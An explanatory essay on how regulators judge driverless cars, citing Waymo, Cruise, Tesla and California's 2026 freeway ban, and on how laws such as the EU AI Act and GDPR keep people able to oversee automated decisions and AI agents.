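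Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him.

These numbers are too small to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than average drivers. At one fatal crash per 56 million miles, average drivers would have had about 2.3 over that distance. They would have had none about 10% of the time, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

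A large improvement in safety takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths, a billion miles would very probably be enough to show that they were safer than people. Koopman puts the distance needed at about 2 billion miles. Until the cars have driven that far, a regulator has to use injuries to infer the effect on deaths. This is reasonable because most of what makes a crash injure people also makes it kill them, though a rare fault at high speed could make injuries a poor guide to deaths.

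### Bans, human operators and drivers' jobs

Several American states and cities restrict driverless vehicles or have tried to. New York has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and when Waymo got a permit to test in New York City in 2025, it had to put a specialist in the driver's seat. Boston councillors proposed in 2025 that every automated vehicle carry a human safety operator. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require one in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both.

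Some of the reasons for such rules concern safety. Waymo's record comes from cities with hardly any snow, so Boston can fairly ask how the cars cope with a January storm. A taxi's record is also weak evidence of how safely a loaded truck would drive. These concerns justify asking for local trials, but they no longer apply once the trials go well. A permanent human operator is a poor safety measure anyway, because someone who watches a reliable car all day stops paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

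The other reason is to protect drivers' jobs, which deserves separate consideration. Many drivers have borrowed to buy their cars and have few other jobs open to them that pay as well. If a whole city's drivers lose their work within two years, they will be looking for new jobs at the same time. A driver may reasonably ask why she should bear the loss when passengers and shareholders get the gains. Some passengers also need a person to help them to the door.

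A ban would be a harmful way to help her, though. In a hypothetical city where driverless taxis would replace human drivers for 20 million miles a year on the same streets, a ban would lead to about 62 more injury crashes a year on Waymo's figures, four of them involving a serious injury or death. If a full-time driver covers 30,000 miles a year, the ban would protect about 670 jobs. Giving each of those drivers a single payment of $20,000, roughly what Beraja and Zorzi thought necessary for displaced workers, would cost about $13 million in total.

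The mileage per driver and the clean swap are both assumptions, and officials may doubt that their city will pay the compensation. In that case, gradually increasing the number of permits would be a fair compromise. But officials who want to protect jobs should say so, because no amount of safety evidence will end a safety rule whose real purpose is to protect jobs.

#### Sweden

Timbro, a free-market think tank in Stockholm, has criticised Sweden's rules for holding back driverless cars. A 2017 ordinance lets companies run trials of automated vehicles with a permit from the Transport Agency. The company must show that the trial is safe, and a human driver, who may be outside the vehicle, must be responsible for it.

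The criticism is partly justified, because a rule written for trials holds a company back once it wants to run an ordinary service. The burden of requiring a driver outside the car could range from modest, if one person could look after many cars, to heavy, if each car needed its own driver.

Delay probably also does less harm in Sweden than in the United States. Sweden has roughly a fifth as many road deaths per head, so a car that prevented the same share of deaths would save far fewer lives per head. The Transport Agency also can't rely on American results for icy roads. These are good reasons to test carefully, but they don't justify the lack of a clear route from a trial to a regular service.

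### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, but she survived.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but that a bad internet connection had often interrupted it and staff hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

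The suspension was fairly quick, but the process before it was weak because the state depended on the company to tell it what had happened. A rule requiring companies to hand over complete recordings after any injury would have avoided the argument about the internet connection.

The official penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Losing its permits and the public's trust did far more damage, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The backlash that Kalra feared ruined Cruise, but the rest of the industry kept operating.

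### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot raises a different problem, because the driver has to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating it in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more warnings.

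NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to have played a part. It then opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued. In October 2025 it began investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

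A court went further than the regulator had. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it to punish the company. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

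This looks more like insufficient vigilance by the regulator than anything in Waymo's case does. The recall came more than two years after the investigation began, and the remedy was mostly more warnings, which do little for people who have stopped paying attention. In NHTSA's defence, it had to prove a defect in a system whose manual told drivers to watch the road. It also lacked mileage data from comparable driving, so it couldn't easily tell whether Autopilot made crashes more common overall. A large verdict gives carmakers a reason to be careful, but this one came six years after the death.

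### The freeway bar

By November 2026 Waymo had a very good record but also a recurring fault. Three of its driverless cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In the same week, another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing on the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

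Waymo's cars had shown the same fault in May, when they drove into work zones. The company then accepted restrictions and made corrections, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to deal with the problem.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway service outside its two Californian areas, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but its cars kept working on city streets. By the end of November it had issued two more safety recalls, one without a fix yet, Carscoops reported. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, and as of early December there was no report that it had been lifted.

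The absence of injuries is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if one in every 20 such incursions hurt a worker, there would be an 86% chance that three would injure no one. Waymo's 82% figure doesn't help much, because it excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a useful comparison.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, had argued in July that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video". That is the right way to judge whether the cars are safer overall, but a few incidents can be enough to reveal a fault. When one person mistakenly drives into a work zone, other drivers don't become more likely to do it, but every Waymo runs much the same software. If three cars make the same mistake, hundreds more would probably make it in the same place, so a regulator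 can ask for a repair without waiting for a crash.

Later evidence could change the verdict on the DMV's decision:

- It was too strict if Waymo's freeway records turn out to show fewer injuries than human drivers cause on the same roads, work zones included, and no unusual danger to workers. It will also become too strict if the DMV keeps the bar long after the fault has gone.
- It was too late if cars kept entering work zones between June and November and the DMV knew, or could have known by asking.
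- It was about right if Waymo finds a specific cause, shows in tests that it has fixed it, returns to the freeways within months, and the incursions stop.

The third looks most likely on present evidence. The DMV acted after a milder remedy had failed, and it restricted only the roads where the fault had appeared. If the DMV published the tests that Waymo has to pass, this would be easier to judge, and neither side could change the requirements later.

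### Approval before use, or recalls afterwards

Other countries ask for more evidence before a driverless car carries its first passenger.

| | Before use | After a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The government authorises the car, which must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | It can fine the company or suspend the authorisation |
| European Union | A national authority approves the type of vehicle under common rules | Authorities can order a recall or withdraw the approval |
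| United States, federal | The maker certifies that the car meets vehicle standards, which don't test how well software drives | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |
| California | The company needs state permits to test, to operate without a driver and to charge passengers | The state can restrict or suspend the permits |

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and expects the full system in the second half of 2027. The EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. American federal law limits numbers only for cars that don't meet the ordinary standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. A maker can get an exemption for up to 2,500 of them a year.

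British ministers have set a demanding standard in the careful and competent driver, since the average driver is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. But Kalra and Paddock's calculations show that no company can prove a low death rate before it runs a large service, so officials have to rely on track tests, simulations and the company's own explanation of why the car is safe. They could well find a bad design choice this way, like the one-second delay before braking in Uber's test car, but are unlikely to find a fault that appears once in several million miles.

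Recalls, by contrast, address faults after cars are on the road, so NHTSA doesn't need to foresee every fault, and a company can update its whole fleet quickly. But somebody may get hurt before the regulator sees a pattern, and the repair may not work. Waymo's June recall didn't keep its cars out of work zones in November.

Countries that wait to allow driverless cars also benefit from the experience of those that allow them sooner. British officials can study 271 million miles of driverless travel on roads shared with American pedestrians, then check how London differs. This is sensible for Britain, but if every government had waited, there would be no such data to study.

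California's permits combine the two approaches. A company can start with a few cars and a human at the wheel, then ask for permission to do more, and the state can withdraw part of that permission. If the state could only accept or reject Waymo as a whole, it would have had to choose in November between leaving road workers at risk and closing a city service that prevents injuries.

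## Keeping people able to oversee and take over

California can take driverless cars off its freeways, but lawmakers often allow a risky machine as long as a person watches it. This works only if that person can still notice a mistake and intervene.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed duties of this kind. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

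1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
5. stop it safely.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but awareness is only a partial remedy. Explaining the bias to Skitka's students didn't help them notice problems that the machine hadn't flagged. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticises the law for concentrating on makers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can warn a loan officer about automation bias, but her bank controls her workload, which might be 60 applications a day.

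The bank has duties too, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. In Skitka's experiment a second person made no difference, but those pairs worked side by side. If two people each miss 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. In practice they will be looking at the same photograph, so the share they both miss is probably between 16% and 40%.

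Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

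A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

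#### When the rules apply

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance weren't ready.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
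| Systems already in use on those dates | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Systems already in use that are intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A bank that installs its scoring software before December 2027 may therefore never have to comply, as long as nobody significantly redesigns the software. The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

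Article 22 could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the EU's governments seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own until February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the governments and Parliament reach a deal.

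### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a risk score that critics consider inaccurate. The agency promises that an official will review every score, which makes the critics' objection seem less urgent. But the official usually accepts the score, and when she overrides it, she is often wrong. The public ends up with a system it might have rejected without the promised review.

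Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it.

The experiments on automation bias support the first half of his argument. The second half is harder to test because nobody knows which systems governments would have dropped without the promise of a reviewer. The Dutch benefits scandal fits the second half fairly well, since officials reviewed the high-risk applications without being told why the scores were high. Robodebt doesn't fit, because the Australian government sent out its debt notices without any human review.

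Green's test could also be too strict if agencies applied it only to new systems. Officials working without an algorithm make mistakes too, and nobody asks them to prove their accuracy first. A fairer test would be whether the algorithm and its overseer together do better than the current process.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal overseer can also end up taking the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

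One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors, but Elish drew attention to the system that had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then suddenly required it.

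The Tempe crash is a less clear case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had chosen not to watch the road, so she had some control over what happened. But Uber had removed several safeguards, and she was the only one who faced criminal punishment.

Blaming the loan officer would be much less justified. She has time to check only 16 of her 60 daily applications properly, but her name is also on the other 44. If one of those 44 goes badly wrong, the manager who set her workload should answer for it.

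### Oversight as a right to be heard

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it, and treating the people it affects with respect. Someone who loses her benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software.

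People who hear appeals may also be better at finding mistakes than people who monitor a machine, because the applicant tells them where to look. Suppose the three wrong decisions among the loan officer's 60 are all refusals. Two of those applicants appeal, along with eight others the bank was right to refuse. If she spends half an hour on each appeal, she can review all ten in five hours and could correct two mistakes. If she instead spent an eight-hour day checking 16 applications at random, she would find 0.8 mistakes on average.

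People don't appeal when a bank gives them a loan it should have refused, though, and many people with a good case don't appeal because they are frightened or don't know that they can. A bank would therefore still need to check some decisions at random. Green's criticism applies strongly to a person who is supposed to catch the machine's errors as they happen, but much less to a person who hears complaints and has the power to act on them.

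### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

A rule that requires human review can be both too strict and too lenient, because it may delay good decisions and still let bad ones through. The reviewer may also reverse correct decisions.

Let $e$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $r$ the share of right decisions that she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

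$$ce > r(1-e).$$

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions a year, and the reviewer corrects 30% of its errors and wrongly reverses 1% of its right decisions.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors she corrects | 300 | 60 |
| Errors she adds | 90 | 98 |
| Errors with review | 790 | 238 |

The same reviewer helps with the worse machine but does harm with the better one. At ten minutes a case, reviewing also takes her almost 1,700 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, while the applicants wait.

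The table treats all errors alike. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits may do far more harm than wrongly paying them for another month. A reviewer who reconsidered only refusals could therefore do some good even if she increased the total number of errors.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. Many of the experiments used short, artificial tasks, so the results may not apply to experts who know their cases well.

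### What a workable duty needs

An overseer needs competence, time, information and authority, and someone has to measure her performance. Articles 14 and 26 cover some of these requirements better than others.

| What the overseer needs | What Articles 14 and 26 require | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence and training | Test her on cases without the AI |
| Time | Only "necessary support" | Compare her caseload with how long a proper check takes |
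| Information | The ability to interpret the output | See whether she gets the evidence as well as the score |
| Authority | The power to override and stop the system | See whether her decisions stand, and whether overriding hurts her career |
| Measured performance | Nothing explicit | Count the known errors she catches and the right decisions she reverses |

Measured performance may be the most useful addition, because a bad result would show that one of the other four is missing. An officer's override rate is a poor measure on its own, since an officer who overrules 5% of decisions could be catching real mistakes or following her own prejudices. The World Economic Forum article recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, which is a better test than whether a reviewer is present.

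AI agents leave the people overseeing them especially short of time and information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes three minutes to consider, the user needs ten hours. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do. Careless approvals could also make later agents worse if developers train on them.

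Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the management idea of "span of control", the number of people one manager can supervise, to AI agents. They think it is crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They also want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. An agent designed this way might ask for ten approvals a day instead of 200, giving the user time to think about each one.

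### Practice without the machine

Organisations can also try to keep their people competent, most directly by having them do the work unaided from time to time, as pilots do. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, because it had seen more errors in manual flying. It repeated the advice in 2017, but airlines don't have to follow it.

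The evidence from real pilots is encouraging but limited. A 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues found that how well airline pilots handled the aircraft was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. This correlation doesn't prove that the practice made them better. Since automation seems to weaken pilots' thinking more than their handling, practice sessions should also include diagnosing faults and deciding what to do.

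Practising without AI can harm the people who depend on the work. Based on the Swedish breast-screening figures, radiologists who worked without AI on one shift in ten would miss about seven more of every 1,000 cancers. They could instead practise on old scans with known outcomes, as pilots use simulators to practise for emergencies. This would take time, but it wouldn't put patients at risk, and the radiologists would find out immediately what they had missed.

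The commuter could drive herself to work every Friday. This would keep her used to traffic, but she would need a skid pan or a simulator to learn to brake on ice. Nobody seems to know how much practice most jobs require, so employers would have to test people and adjust the amount.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who see the software's answer first tend to shift their judgement towards it. They can avoid this by recording their own judgement before the software shows its answer. This also gives them practice on every case and gives their employer a record of how good their unaided judgement is.

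Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment on choosing healthier meals. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown it with an explanation. They still followed some wrong advice, and they liked these designs less.

Planning before using AI may help in a similar way. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, the software prompted one group to specify their goals and divide up the task before it produced a draft. That group wrote better briefs than the other group, both then and the second time, when they had no prompts. They also seemed to remember more about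 the topics three days later, but they rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding than the other group did.

The comparison was randomised, but the researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance. Both briefs came from a single session, so the study provides little evidence about whether the benefit would last for months. Kewenig and colleagues also cite a study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a chatbot. Those students did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI.

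The evidence for deciding or planning first comes mostly from laboratory and online experiments. In an office, people who find these steps annoying may type anything to get past them. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the work, so the loan officer could do it for at most 16 applications a day. Deciding first makes most sense for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

### Planted errors

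People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In a laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Organisations can plant known errors for the people overseeing a system to find. Airport security systems do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then showing the screener whether she caught them. The fakes give her more to find, and her employer can measure how well she does. It is hard to tell how much the fakes help screeners detect real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

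Suppose a machine makes one mistake per 1,000 cases, and its owner adds 20 cases with planted errors to every 1,000. The reviewer has only 2% more work but about 20 times as many errors to find. If she catches 14 of the 20, her measured catch rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Narrowing that range to about 60% to 79% would take 100 planted errors, so her employer shouldn't judge her on one bad week.

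Planted errors have to look like real ones, or people will learn to recognise the fakes. The owner also has to remove them reliably, since a planted debt notice that reached a real person would be a serious mistake. Too many planted errors could make the reviewer distrust a good machine and reverse its correct decisions. Engineers can plant hazards in a driving simulator, but not on a real motorway.

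### Tutors that hold back answers

Learners have no skill to preserve yet, so it makes more sense to change how the AI helps them. A guided tutor gives hints and lets the learner do the part she is trying to learn. In the Turkish school trial, pupils with this kind of tutor avoided the poor exam results of pupils with an unrestricted chatbot, but did no better than pupils without AI. The trial took place in real classrooms, so its evidence is more realistic than most of the evidence on reviewers.

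Hints aren't always necessary, because a good example can teach a lot if the learner studies it and then writes something herself. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with AI-generated examples. They put in less effort than others, yet later wrote better letters on their own than people who had personal feedback from human editors.

A school has to spend time preparing good hints, and pupils can still open an ordinary chatbot in another window. An employer has more control over which tools its juniors use at work, but has to accept that they will take longer on some tasks.

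### Watching the driver

A driver-monitoring system uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. If she isn't, the car warns her with increasing insistence and may eventually slow down and stop. In Tempe, the test driver looked down for 26.5 seconds one lap before the crash. Such a system could have sounded an alarm a few seconds into that look.

These systems vary widely in quality. In March 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Since July 2026, new cars in the EU have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers.

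Studies of driver assistance on real roads have revealed more about drivers' attention than about crashes. An IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot found that drivers learned how its reminders worked and responded just in time to avoid a stronger warning. They responded more quickly, but some also did other things more often between reminders. Drivers can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor more easily than a camera that tracks their eyes.

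The cameras are fairly cheap. The bigger drawbacks are false alarms, which annoy drivers until they look for a way to switch the system off, and the loss of privacy. A car could reduce the privacy loss by processing the pictures on board and deleting them immediately.

### Keeping some tasks for people

An organisation can also have people do some tasks that a machine could do. In a 1996 laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants used a flight simulation in which automation monitored the engine instruments. Some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the session. When the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than participants whose automation had run throughout.

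This suggests that a short spell of doing the work can restore attention. It doesn't show that such spells preserve skills over several years. The idea is most plausible if the organisation chooses tasks that teach something. A law firm might let AI handle routine document searches but have juniors draft one contract in five, with a senior lawyer checking the result.

Training lawyers this way slows the firm's work and leads to more corrections, and the firm may then lose the trained lawyer to a rival. Clients may also object to paying for hours that a machine could have saved. So firms will probably reserve fewer tasks for people than their profession needs, unless clients, insurers or regulators ask for evidence that staff can work unaided.

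### When it is safer to remove the person

Sometimes none of these remedies is good enough. A person can't help if the danger develops faster than she can react, or if checking the machine requires information she can't get. She does more harm than good if she overturns more right decisions than wrong ones. Keeping her there may also give others an excuse to leave out a better safeguard, as when Uber relied on its test driver for emergency braking.

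Suppose a machine fails ten times in a million uses. An inattentive human monitor catches one of those failures, while an automatic backup catches eight and leaves two. But the backup has to work when the main system doesn't. If half of the failures also disabled the backup, it would catch only four and leave six. That is still better than the monitor, but an engineer who assumed the two systems failed independently would expect two uncaught failures instead of six, and so think the machine three times as safe as it was.

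The US Air Force has used such a backup in its F-16 fighters since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then hands back control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them had lost consciousness, so neither training nor a warning would have helped them.

The right backup depends on the job. A driverless car needs to be able to stop somewhere safe, while an AI agent that handles money might need a spending limit and a delay during which its owner can cancel a payment. In welfare, halting a system that issues debt notices protects the people it might wrongly accuse. But halting one that pays benefits could leave recipients without food, so the safe default for them is to keep paying while somebody looks into the problem.

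People could still hear appeals, check random samples and shut down the whole system if the same fault kept appearing. This work would give them more time than watching every case as it happens. Article 22 of the GDPR already allows roughly this arrangement for some automated decisions, as long as the person affected can get a human to reconsider. The organisation should test the backup before it lets the human monitors go, because they may be out of practice if it needs them again.
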